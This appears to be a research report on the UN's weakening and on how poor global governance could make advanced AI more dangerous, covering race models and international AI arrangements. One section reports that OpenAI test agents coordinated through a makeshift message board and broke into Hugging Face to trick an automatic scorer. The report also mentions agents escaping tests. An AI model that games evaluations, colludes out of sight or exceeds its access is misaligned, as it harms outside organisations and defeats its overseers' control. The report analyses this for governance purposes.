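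| Peacekeeping | $2.25 billion | $2.95 billion |
| Total | $4.28 billion | $4.26 billion |

Some of this debt is much older than the present dispute. In 1994 Congress capped the American share of peacekeeping costs at 25 per cent, less than the UN charges, so unpaid dues build up even under US governments friendly to the UN. Because of the shortage of money, the UN has cut its regular budget for 2026 to $3.45 billion, 15 per cent less than in 2025, and is eliminating about 2,900 posts, or 19 per cent of its staffing.

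### Security and arms control

In 2025 the Security Council passed its fewest resolutions in 35 years, according to *The UN Isn't Declining. It's Decomposing* (Patrick and Zaritsky, 2026), a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. Four vetoes, two of them American, contributed to this.

The number of resolutions is an imperfect measure, because many are routine and one important decision can matter more than a dozen others. The Council was also much less active for most of the Cold War, passing only one resolution in 1959, yet the UN survived.

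Patrick and Zaritsky's main argument is that the UN is breaking down unevenly. They blame the United States for supporting some of its functions while letting others decline. The United States still backs UN sanctions, for example, but when Russia vetoed the renewal in 2024 of the panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea, the Biden administration set up a substitute outside the UN. In 2023 the United States voted to let the UN help fund missions led by the African Union, but in 2025 it blocked adequate funding for the one in Somalia. To fight gangs in Haiti, it has promoted a force that the UN doesn't run.

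American demands for political conditions led to the first dispute in fifteen years over whether to renew the peacekeeping mission in South Sudan. Patrick and Zaritsky think the United States is moving such missions "toward closure, not success".

Their account explains the mixed evidence better than a story of general decline does. But moving work elsewhere may not always weaken protection. A coalition that monitors North Korea without Russia can at least publish its findings, which the old panel can no longer do. However, such a coalition has less claim to speak for the world, and countries outside it may dismiss its findings more easily.

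Arms control has suffered more. The last limits on American and Russian long-range warheads ended when New START expired in February 2026, almost six years after the last inspections under it. International inspectors lost track of Iran's highly enriched uranium after Israel and the United States bombed nuclear sites there in June 2025. Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty failed to agree on a final document at their 2015 and 2022 review conferences. Neither failure ended the treaty or the inspections it requires, so a failed review is a sign of disagreement more than of collapse.

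### An empty chair in New York

António Guterres's term as UN secretary-general ends on 31 December 2026, and the UN has not chosen a successor. The Security Council must recommend a candidate to the General Assembly, and any of the Council's five permanent members can block one. The Council held its tenth informal vote on 30 November and again failed to agree on a candidate, according to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026).

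Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica, the head of the UN's trade agency, led with 11 votes for and four against, but two of those against came from permanent members. Lana Nusseibeh, an Emirati diplomat, had eight for and five against, only one of them from a permanent member. The American ambassador said that all 15 members wanted a decision before the end of the year but that the Council might need "contingency plans".

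The UN Charter has no rule for what happens if the UN cannot agree on its next Secretary-General (Massoud, 2026, *What happens if the UN cannot agree on Antonio Guterres's successor?*). Diplomats have suggested that one of Guterres's deputies could run the organisation temporarily.

The UN has managed without an agreed candidate before. In 1950, the Soviet Union vetoed a second term for Trygve Lie, the first Secretary-General, so the General Assembly extended his term by three years. The Soviet government refused to deal with him, and he resigned in 1952. The Security Council also took until December to choose a new Secretary-General in 1981 and 1996. So a late decision would be fairly normal, but the post has never been vacant for long.

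### What still works

Most of the UN system was still operating in late 2026. It had 193 member states and 11 peacekeeping missions with over 44,000 personnel from more than 110 countries. *The State of the UN* (Carver, 2026), a review for the Foreign Policy Centre in London, describes the organisation as weaker than it has been for decades but still doing an enormous amount of humanitarian and development work. Technical cooperation also continues, with aircraft crossing borders under common safety rules and countries sharing weather data every day.

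Countries have also continued to report outbreaks. Ethiopia confirmed its first outbreak of Marburg virus, a relative of Ebola, in November 2025, and the World Health Organization sent specialists and supplies to help contain it.

Governments are also still making new rules. In May 2025 the WHO's members adopted a pandemic agreement without the United States, but they postponed the hardest question, which was how to share virus samples and the vaccines developed from them. A treaty to protect marine life in international waters came into force on 17 January 2026, ten days after Trump ordered the United States to leave 66 organisations.

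Other countries have filled some of the gaps, but not the largest ones. China promised the WHO an extra $500 million over five years, whereas the United States had given it about $1.3 billion in 2022 and 2023. The United States contributed $14.27 billion to the whole UN system in 2024, compared with a combined $7.86 billion from Germany and Britain, the next largest donors.

The American retreat is only partial. The government pledged $2 billion for UN humanitarian relief in 2026, and Congress agreed to fund UN programmes that the White House had wanted to eliminate, according to Devex's *US funding pledge insufficient to avert UN financial woes*. Members that owe two years' dues can lose their General Assembly vote, and a UN spokesman confirmed that the September payment removed this risk for the United States in 2027, according to the Thai news site RYT9 (2026). Protecting that vote suggests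 that the government has not given up on the UN.

The UN has been through similar crises before. In 1964 the Soviet Union and France refused to pay for peacekeeping missions they opposed. The General Assembly avoided formal votes for almost a whole session so that it wouldn't have to decide whether the two countries had lost their right to vote. In the late 1990s the United States came close to losing its vote over unpaid dues. Congress then agreed to pay much of the debt in return for reforms and a lower American share of the budget.

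Members that leave may also come back and do useful work. The Soviet Union stopped taking part in the WHO in 1949 and returned in the mid-1950s. In 1958 it proposed the worldwide campaign that eventually eradicated smallpox.

Adonis (2026), in *At 81, the UN is only just alive*, sees little new in the UN's weakness but thinks it would be a tragedy to lose even this minimal framework. The comparison with earlier crises has limits, however. In those crises the UN's largest funder usually wanted it to survive, and by the 1970s the superpowers were adding limits on nuclear weapons rather than letting the last ones expire.

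### Which marks of collapse are present?

All four marks of collapse are visible in late 2026, but none extends across the whole system.

| Mark | Position in late 2026 | Present? |
|---|---|---|
| Members leave | The United States is leaving dozens of bodies, but few others have followed | Partly |
| Dues go unpaid | The United States owes the UN $4.26 billion, though it has resumed some payments | Yes |
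| Governments ignore rulings | Russia has defied a 2022 order from the UN's highest court to halt its invasion of Ukraine | Yes, but this is not new |
| Inspections stop | Inspections of American and Russian nuclear arsenals have ended, but those of civilian nuclear plants continue in most countries | Partly |

Ignored court rulings are the weakest evidence of recent change, because they are not new. In 1986, while other parts of the international system were growing stronger, the United States rejected an International Court of Justice judgment against its support for rebels in Nicaragua.

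Unpaid dues and lost inspections are more serious because they have lasted for years and involve the countries the institutions depend on most. The problems also extend beyond one field. Over the same period, nuclear limits have ended, the United States has left the WHO, and the WTO's appeals body has remained paralysed.

This is still decay, not collapse in the strict sense. Countries still report outbreaks, most nuclear inspections continue, and some WTO members use a substitute for the appeals process they lost. The exception is control of the largest nuclear arsenals, where a failure could kill the most people in a single day. The rules, monitoring and enforcement for those arsenals have all gone, so it is fair to say that their governance has collapsed.

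### Forecasts

Predictions about the UN in 2026 were mostly expressed in words rather than numbers, which makes them hard to test. Guterres's warning of imminent financial collapse has not come true so far. In June the General Assembly changed the UN's financial rules to ease its cash shortage, and the United States made its payment three months later. The warning may have helped prevent the collapse, so it was not necessarily a bad forecast.

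Rafael Grossi, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, sees no immediate danger to the UN but expects a slower decline, "more of a slow death kind of thing". The Russian state outlet Sputnik quoted his remarks in *UN Is Slowly Dying* (2026). Grossi was a candidate for Secretary-General at the time, so he had an interest in presenting the organisation as badly in need of new leadership.

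Comfort Ero, who heads the International Crisis Group, a conflict research organisation, argues that the UN's decline is not inevitable. In *The UN's decline is a choice*, Ero (2026) sees the selection of a new leader as a chance for governments to rally round the UN. Her colleague Richard Gowan had been fairly confident of a deal on the new leader by Christmas, but in early December he told the Associated Press that a vacuum at the top was becoming more credible "with each passing day".

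The base rates support Grossi's picture more than a sudden end. The UN is old, global and large, and serves many purposes, all of which are associated with long survival. But those rates measure only whether an organisation still exists, and more than a third of Gray's observations were of organisations that met without achieving their main aim. The UN is therefore more likely to lose its role in peace and security, while keeping its buildings, members and humanitarian work, than to dissolve. A war between great powers is the main thing that could change this forecast, since organisations ended at the highest rate in the decades of the two world wars.

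## How could weak global governance make advanced AI more dangerous?

Weak global governance could make advanced AI more dangerous by leaving rivals free to race to build transformative AI, meaning AI able to change the economy and the balance of power at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. If two states each expect the first to build it to dominate the other, each has a reason to hurry and may skip safety work to save time. Both would be safer if both slowed down, but without working institutions neither can check what the other is doing.

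The main fear is a failure of alignment, which is the work of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. If alignment failed in a system too powerful for anyone to correct, people could permanently lose control of their future.

### When caution costs speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, turned this worry into a small mathematical model. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level x, which chance sets anywhere between 0 and a maximum µ, with every value equally likely. Each then chooses a level of caution s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is

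x − s,

and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' caution makes no difference.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The number µ measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. If µ is 10, cutting corners rarely changes who wins, but if µ is 0.5, a reckless team can beat a far more skilled one.

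The authors then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. Take two teams with µ = 1.5 and e = 1, and suppose that neither knows how skilled anyone is, including itself. If a team reduces its caution by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. But half the time it would have won anyway, and in those cases the cut only adds ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

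s × e/µ = 1/2, so s = µ/(2e) = 0.75.

Both teams therefore choose a caution level of 0.75, and the race has a 25 per cent chance of ending in disaster. If µ were 0.5, they would choose 0.25 and the chance of disaster would be 75 per cent. With n teams the formula becomes s = µ/(en), up to a maximum of 1. A team with no rivals would choose complete safety, so all the danger in this model comes from competition.

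### Enmity, numbers and information

The result changes when the teams know each other's skill. Let Δ be the leader's advantage in skill over the runner-up. The runner-up can overtake only by being less cautious than the leader by at least Δ, which would give it a chance of success of about s − Δ. Staying behind is worth (1 − e) × s. It has no reason to overtake once these are equal, which happens when the leader's caution is

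s = Δ/e.

With full enmity (a value of 1), a lead of 0.3 allows the leader a caution level of only 0.3, and the risk of disaster is 70 per cent. If enmity is 0.5, the same lead allows a caution level of 0.6. A lead at least as large as the level of enmity allows complete safety.

In a third case, each team knows only its own skill. Skilled teams are then fairly careful because they will probably win anyway, while weak teams take more risks to have any chance of winning. The table applies the equations for all three cases to a race with µ = 1.5. The percentages illustrate how the model works and are not forecasts.

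| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| 2 | 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 40% | 58% | 54% |
| 5 | 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |

Lower enmity reduces the risk in every row. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that nations could reduce enmity by sharing discoveries, merging projects or agreeing on common aims.

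Having more teams usually increases the danger, but it can reduce it when teams know only their own skill and skill matters a lot, because a weak and reckless team is then less likely to win. For example, with µ (the importance of skill) at 5 and enmity at 0.5, the risk is 3 per cent with two teams and 1.3 per cent with five.

The most surprising result is that ignorance is always safest, because a team that doesn't know where it stands cannot tell whether cutting corners will help. Whether public knowledge is safer than private knowledge depends on enmity and on µ. These results are awkward for arms control, because inspections are meant to give rivals information about each other.

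### Luck, laggards and second thoughts

That conclusion about information depends partly on an unrealistic assumption, that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allow for luck. If two states have scores k₁ and k₂, the first wins with probability

exp(m × k₁) / [exp(m × k₁) + exp(m × k₂)].

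Here m is the "decisiveness" of the race. A lead of 0.3 gives a 57 per cent chance of winning if m is 1, but a 95 per cent chance if m is 10. As m grows without limit, this model approaches the earlier one.

More decisive races are usually more dangerous because a small cut in caution raises the chance of winning by more. Decisiveness also determines whether openness helps. In one simulated race with high enmity, public knowledge was safer than private knowledge when decisiveness (m) was below about 6, and more dangerous above that. States tend to relax when they learn they are far apart, but cut corners to get ahead when they learn they are close. Openness therefore seems more useful early in a technology's development, when nobody is sure which methods will work.

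Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists still published important results. As the uncertainty fell, the United States imposed secrecy and spent heavily. It went ahead with the first test even though some physicists still worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. The example fits the model, but the United States also entered the war in those years, which alone would explain much of the change.

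The Cold War missile race shows how secrecy can drive an arms build-up. The United States rushed to close a Soviet lead that did not exist. When it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 long-range missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Credible information might have prevented some of that build-up.

In another version of the model, the loser can also cause a disaster, because it runs dangerous tests too. Each state then benefits less from its own caution, so both become less careful. This version fits AI better, since a system can do harm while its developer is still testing it.

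The danger also depends on how far behind the weaker state is. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models states that can deploy a technology now or wait until they understand it better. If enmity is moderate, or the weaker state is not very capable, that state waits unless it catches up. But a capable weaker state that badly wants to win will risk deploying early, so the shared risk falls if it catches up. Helping the weaker state catch up could therefore make a race safer or more dangerous, depending on how hostile the two sides are.

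An experiment gives some support to the idea that falling behind in a race makes competitors reckless. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), anonymously paired players acted as companies racing for technological supremacy. Over an average of ten rounds, they chose between safe and unsafe development. Falling behind made players more likely to choose unsafe development. This is only modest evidence about states, because governments have advisers and voters, and they have much more to lose than players in an experiment.

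Stafford and colleagues also find that better safety technology can undo some of its own benefit by encouraging states to use more dangerous weapons. In a hypothetical example, a state's most powerful AI weapon has a 40 per cent chance of causing a disaster, so the state uses a weaker one with a 5 per cent chance. Research then halves the powerful weapon's risk to 20 per cent. If this persuades the state to switch to that weapon, the risk of disaster rises from 5 to 20 per cent. Drivers and athletes sometimes respond similarly to protective equipment by taking more risks.

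### What an agreement changes

In the two-team race with µ = 1.5 and full enmity, each team would have an expected payoff of 0.5 if both kept an agreement to be completely safe, compared with 0.375 if they raced. But if one team secretly reduced its caution to 0.9, its chance of winning would rise from 50 to 56 per cent and its payoff to about 0.508. The other team would have the same temptation, so a promise alone would not last.

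Verification and penalties can remove that temptation. Here a small penalty would be enough, because cheating gains at most 0.008. If µ were 0.5, cheating could gain about 0.16, and the penalty would have to be about twenty times as large. If inspectors caught only half of all violations, the penalty would have to double. So an agreement is hardest to enforce when recklessness gives the greatest advantage, which is also when the race is most dangerous.

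Rivals can sometimes punish cheating without a world authority. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Either side can punish cheating by ending the exchange. Similarly, the Non-Proliferation Treaty promises peaceful nuclear technology to states that give up the bomb. But when the rewards of being first are high, such a pact can prevent a race only if the gap between the rivals is neither too small nor too large.

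An agreement cannot change µ, which depends mainly on the technology, make precautions work if nobody knows how to align a powerful system, or bind a team that never joined. Inspections could also reveal who is ahead, which might make the remaining competition fiercer when enmity is high. Ideally, inspectors would check a developer's precautions without disclosing its progress, but how to do this is still unclear. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) includes which verification methods could reduce racing between nations among its open research questions.

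### A developer beyond reach

A safety agreement can still reduce risk when one team stays outside it, though by less than if every team joined. Suppose there are three teams, with µ = 1.5, full enmity and no information about skill. If all three race, each chooses a caution of 0.5 and the risk of disaster is 50 per cent. If two keep a promise to be fully cautious and the third acts in its own interest, the third chooses a caution of about 0.76 and wins 49 per cent of the time, and the risk of disaster falls to 12 per cent.

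A government whose companies obey the agreement's rules will see a reckless outsider pull ahead, and its own politicians may demand that it leave the agreement. To prevent this, the members need a way to stop or slow the outsider.

International law gives states few ways to enforce an agreement on advanced AI. The UN Security Council can order sanctions, but the United States and China, where the leading AI developers are based, can each veto them. The remaining options include restrictions on exports of advanced chips, unilateral sanctions and, at the extreme, sabotage or military attack. Chip restrictions can slow a rival without a treaty, but they also increase hostility. An attack on a data centre could start the kind of war the agreement was supposed to make less likely.

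Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that states already have a legal duty to act on the risk of extinction from AI. They rely on the right to life in human rights law and on the precautionary principle, which holds that scientific uncertainty is no excuse for delaying action against serious harm. They acknowledge that lawyers still dispute the principle's exact content and that no international framework deals with that risk. Even if they are right, someone would have to enforce the duty. Russia's refusal to obey the UN court's order on Ukraine shows how little a ruling can do against a powerful state that rejects it.

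### The break-in at Hugging Face

No international body is responsible for receiving reports of cross-border AI incidents, tracing their source and coordinating the response. On several occasions in 2026, AI agents (systems that use software tools to carry out tasks over many steps) broke into the systems of outside organisations while being tested. The July case, which began at OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, shows what such a response would require.

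OpenAI was testing its agents on a set of hacking problems, some of which may have been unsolvable. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), about 1,200 agents communicated through a file-sharing system they had turned into a message board. About 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, though nobody at OpenAI had told them to attack another company. They already had a way to produce the answers to the test, and their main aim was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it into accepting those answers.

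The attack peaked between 11 and 13 July. On 16 July, Hugging Face announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI system had broken in, but it didn't yet know whose system it was. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its own data. An internal alarm went off at OpenAI on 19 July. OpenAI found evidence of its agents' role on 20 July and publicly accepted responsibility on 21 July.

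Official bodies learned of the attack at different times and in different ways. Hugging Face notified law enforcement and hired outside investigators, according to Security Affairs' *AI Agents Turned Into Attackers*. On 21 July, Thailand's national computer-security team relayed the company's public statement in a notice titled *Hugging Face, Major Open-Source AI Platform, Hacked by Automated AI Agent* (ThaiCERT, 2026). The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, keeps a public record of AI incidents. Its entry on the attack, *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026), contained an AI-generated summary and a disclaimer that it did not represent the OECD's official views.

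OpenAI later requested an independent investigation. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two people from METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. The company gave them about 1,300 agent transcripts but limited the investigation to events between 7 and 13 July. Forlini notes that OpenAI's own report left out the exact instructions the company had given the agents.

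| What a response needs | What took place in July and August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Quick detection by the developer | OpenAI found out about a week after the attack peaked |
| A warning to the victim | Hugging Face discovered the break-in by itself |
| A warning to other countries | Public statements, which national agencies could pass on |
| A way to identify the source | OpenAI identified itself after its own alarm |
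| An independent investigation | A short review, with limits that the company set |

Nuclear treaties offer a precedent for reporting AI incidents. The outside world learned of the April 1986 Chernobyl explosion two days later, when a Swedish power plant detected the radiation. Within five months, states had adopted a treaty requiring early notification of such accidents and another on assistance. A similar agreement for AI would have to define which incidents countries must report and how fast, set up a contact point in each country that is staffed day and night, and require companies to preserve their records.

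Investigators would also need access. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants an investigation to establish which models and safeguards were involved, whether the agents deceived people or colluded, and whether particular training caused the behaviour. This could take weeks or months. A company may reasonably fear that outsiders will expose its trade secrets, and a government may fear the same for its military secrets.

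A reporting treaty would probably have made little difference in July. OpenAI could not report an attack it didn't know about, so the biggest failure was in its own monitoring. An international centre could have sent Hugging Face's evidence to every large developer, which might have led OpenAI to check its records a few days sooner, but the worst was over by then. Both companies are also headquartered in the United States, so one government could deal with both.

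The gap would matter more if a Chinese company's agents had disabled an American power grid, or the reverse. The victim's government might assume that its rival had ordered the attack. To check, it would need a trusted channel and technical evidence within hours, but a developer that took a week to recognise its own agents could not supply that evidence in time.

### Moving to the weakest rules

Strict rules in one country may also push dangerous work to another. Shipowners have long registered vessels in countries such as Panama and Liberia, partly to avoid stricter rules and higher costs at home. An AI company could train or run its systems wherever the rules are lightest, and governments that want its investment could compete by relaxing theirs. Safety would then depend on the country with the weakest rules, much as eradicating a disease depends on the country that controls it least well.

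Developers can move a finished model more easily than the equipment used to train it. Training the largest models requires huge data centres, which take years to build, use a great deal of electricity, and are hard to relocate or hide. A finished model is only a file, though a very large one, and nobody can reliably recall it once thousands of people have copied it. In 2017 the WannaCry attack used a hacking tool stolen from the US National Security Agency and infected computers in about 150 countries, including many in British hospitals.

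Countries have some defenses against lax rules elsewhere. Ports inspect foreign ships regardless of where they are registered, and a large market such as the European Union can block AI products that don't meet its standards. Blocking sales works on companies that want customers, but it does little to stop a criminal group with a copied model or a state developing AI for its own army.

The spread of capable models also helps defenders. When Hugging Face began to analyse the July attack, safety restrictions on leading models blocked its requests because they involved malicious software, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026). The company then turned to GLM, a Chinese model. An agreement that kept such models out of circulation might have denied them to Hugging Face as well as to the attackers.

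### Is diplomacy the wrong priority?

In the race model, an agreement between developers reduces risk more when technical work on alignment is more successful, which bears on the objection that such work matters more than diplomacy. The model assumes that complete caution guarantees safety, but in reality even the most careful developer might fail. Let a be the chance that full precautions work, so the winner succeeds with probability a × s, where s is its level of caution. In the two-team race with µ = 1.5 and full enmity, the teams still choose a caution of 0.75. A perfect agreement would then reduce the risk of disaster from 70 to 60 per cent if a is 0.4, and from 26.5 to 2 per cent if a is 0.98.

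If alignment is very difficult, stopping the race achieves little by itself. But racing can also affect how much alignment research is done. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a contest between the United States and China would leave less time for this research, divert money from it and make it harder for the two countries to cooperate on safety. An agreement that gave researchers several more years could therefore raise a as well as s, if they used the time well. If someone found a cheap and reliable method of alignment that didn't slow development, the race would be much less dangerous, although the winner could still misuse its power.

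Another objection is that a few companies and two governments will decide most of the outcome. On this view, the decline of the UN hardly matters, because the United States could regulate its own companies and negotiate directly with China. Nuclear history and the July break-in partly support this. The main limits on the largest nuclear arsenals came from agreements between two governments, and better US rules could have required OpenAI to monitor its agents more closely.

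An AI agreement is easier to reach when few countries are involved, but that doesn't make it likely. The United States and China would need a way to verify each other's compliance, as satellites and inspectors did for nuclear arsenals, and other countries might have to host inspections or accept limits on chips. A deal between the two would also weaken if a third country caught up. The collapse of global institutions would do less damage to AI safety than a breakdown in relations between the United States and China, though each could make the other more likely.

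### Resilience as an alternative

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, offer a different reason to give treaties less weight. They regard advanced AI as transformative, but expect the pace of its effects to depend on human and organisational change, and very capable models to remain widely available. If so, attempts to limit who has these models will have limited effect, and society needs defences that work when models are misaligned or held by people who would misuse them. They call this resilience the most neglected part of the response to AI risk.

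Resilience could mean more secure software, controls on the synthesis of dangerous DNA, or hospitals that can keep working without computers. A government can start on all of these without waiting for its rivals. These measures would mainly strengthen response and resilience, two of Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' three layers, while an agreement on racing would strengthen the third, prevention.

The July incident partly supports this view. Hugging Face found and contained the attack before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible. But Hugging Face is an AI company with unusual expertise, and a small hospital or water company might not have noticed the attack for months. Resilience can also depend on other countries, since a power grid may run on imported equipment and a new pathogen may arrive from abroad.

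In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor point out that hospitals and other organisations where safety matters adopt new methods slowly, often for good reason. One tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, missed two-thirds of cases when hospitals used it. Slow adoption gives people time to find such faults, but it doesn't protect against agents that break out of a developer's own tests, because they can do so before anyone adopts them.

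Resilience would help least against an AI system that could overcome every human defence. Some researchers doubt that such a system is possible soon, or at all. If it is possible, prevention would have to succeed, much as it would with mirror bacteria.

### The pace of AI and the size of the lead

These disagreements depend heavily on how fast AI changes the world. In *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology*, Kapoor (2025) and forecasters who expect much faster change agreed that AI would behave like a normal tool unless and until strong artificial general intelligence arrives, but they disagreed about the long-term path. If the effects build up over decades, governments can learn from accidents, strengthen their defences and write rules, and institutions that are only decaying would have time to recover.

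If AI starts to speed up AI research, the most dangerous period might last only months. Negotiators worked on the Chemical Weapons Convention for more than a decade, and it took over four more years to come into force. New START took about a year to negotiate, but the United States and Russia already had decades of experience with similar treaties. Rapid progress would make an agreement on AI more valuable but leave much less time to reach one, so working diplomatic channels and tested inspection methods would have to exist beforehand.

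The size of the front-runner's lead matters just as much. A developer that is far ahead has room to be careful even without a treaty, as in the equation s = Δ/e. The outcome would then depend mostly on its technical skill and its government's rules. If rivals are close behind, the developer could lose its lead by being cautious, and that is when a binding, checkable agreement could reduce the danger most.

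The value of a lead measured in months depends on how fast AI is progressing. Three months might hardly matter when progress is slow but amount to a large gap in capability when it is fast. To make use of that gap, the leader would also have to know it was ahead. In 1961, the United States had ten times as many long-range missiles as the Soviet Union, after years of racing to catch up because it believed it was behind.

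## Which international arrangements for advanced AI exist, and do they need the wider system?

By December 2026, governments had created a UN scientific panel, a yearly dialogue, a network of testing institutes and a US-China channel for AI incidents. None can make a developer stop training a dangerous model. European Union law has the most force over foreign companies, but mainly over those that want to sell in Europe.

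| Arrangement | What it can do | What it cannot compel |
|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | Publish assessments for every government | Access to companies' models or records |
| Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Bring governments together each year | Any change in their policies |
| Network of national AI institutes | Compare and improve methods of testing | Testing, unless national law requires it |
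| Paris Declaration | Put promises on record | Keeping them |
| EU AI Act | Evaluate models, restrict sales and impose fines | Changes by a developer that stays out of the EU market |
| US–China incident channel | Carry warnings and questions | A report or an answer from either side |

### The UN's panel, dialogue and summit

The UN General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue in August 2025, according to the Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era*. The panel's 40 members assess evidence but do not prescribe policy or cover military AI. One co-chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, said in Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026) that science cannot yet guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm.

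The panel can work fairly quickly. By late September it had described how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). But the panel has no inspectors and depends on what companies and investigators disclose.

The Global Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The panel released its preliminary report there, and Secretary-General António Guterres announced several voluntary schemes, including a pledge on child safety and a fund for AI (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026, *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*). Guterres later said that 111 of the countries taking part had never joined any discussion of AI before. The Dialogue therefore gives a voice to countries that other forums leave out, but most of them have no frontier developer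 to regulate.

On 23 November the UN and Barbados held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. Guterres asked states to begin talks on a framework for managing AI risks, with common approaches to testing, basic transparency and independent oversight, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). He wanted the talks to finish within a year (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)), by which time his successor will be in office.

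Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, suggested that buyers should be able to cut off a model in an emergency, as a condition of sale. A country could seek this without a treaty. A small country has little bargaining power to demand it alone, but a group of buyers might succeed. The cutoff would protect a bank in Barbados from a model it had bought, but not from attacks from abroad by someone else's AI agents.

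### Promises outside the UN

In September 2026 the leaders of Norway and Finland published a joint appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Its 22 signatories, including the leaders of Germany, Canada, Singapore and Kenya, asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, "enable verification", and bring states together when AI passed certain levels of capability. Neither the United States nor China signed.

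Nine governments and nine companies went further in Paris on 9 November. In the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), developers promised to have ways of shutting down their models, even during training and internal use. This matters because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing. OpenAI and Hugging Face signed, but the original signatories did not include Google, Meta or any Chinese company.

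The signatories were much more cautious about reporting incidents to each other, agreeing only to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help". The declaration sets no penalties, and the French safety group CeSIA said it lacked teeth (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026)). American executives had signed a similarly weak accord in September after a White House meeting. They called it "morally binding" and agreed to police themselves (Euronews, *AI executives sign accord to 'self-police' after White House meeting* (2026)).

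Britain hopes to get a broader agreement, the Manchester Compact, when it chairs the G20 in 2027. The compact would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026). Unlike the Paris group, the G20 includes both the United States and China, but its leaders' agreements are not legally binding. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of Politico's reporting, lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a tight timetable among the obstacles. Britain plans to seek this agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law at home, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), so a delay in the G20 could delay British rules too.

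The Paris signatories want national AI institutes to make their test results easier to compare. A network of these institutes began in 2024 with ten members, including the United States, Britain, Japan and Kenya but not China. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The institutes have the technical staff that the UN panel lacks, but in most countries they can examine an unreleased model only if its developer agrees.

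### Laws with some force

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted the first legally binding treaty on AI in May 2024. The treaty's drafters kept its principles general, and Druzin and colleagues point out that it does not specifically address existential risk.

The EU's AI Act is more demanding. It applies to any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever the company is based, and it sets extra duties for models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate such models, restrict their sale, and fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

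Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to investigate OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had escaped from tests. Some lawyers think the Act's research exemption covers those tests. If they are right, the strongest international power over AI companies applies only once a product reaches the market, and a developer could cause a disaster before then.

### What the United States will and won't accept

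"We totally reject global governance of AI," the White House adviser Michael Kratsios said in February 2026, objecting to "bureaucracies and centralised control", according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). The US government's AI Action Plan, quoted in CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power*, said that many international efforts promote "burdensome regulations" and values at odds with American ones, and warned of growing Chinese influence over them.

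US officials are still open to narrower cooperation. Jacob Helberg of the State Department said the White House was "highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of governance", but open to working with others on certain security threats (Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026)). In September, Kratsios told the Security Council that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Two days later, the White House announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for reporting incidents.

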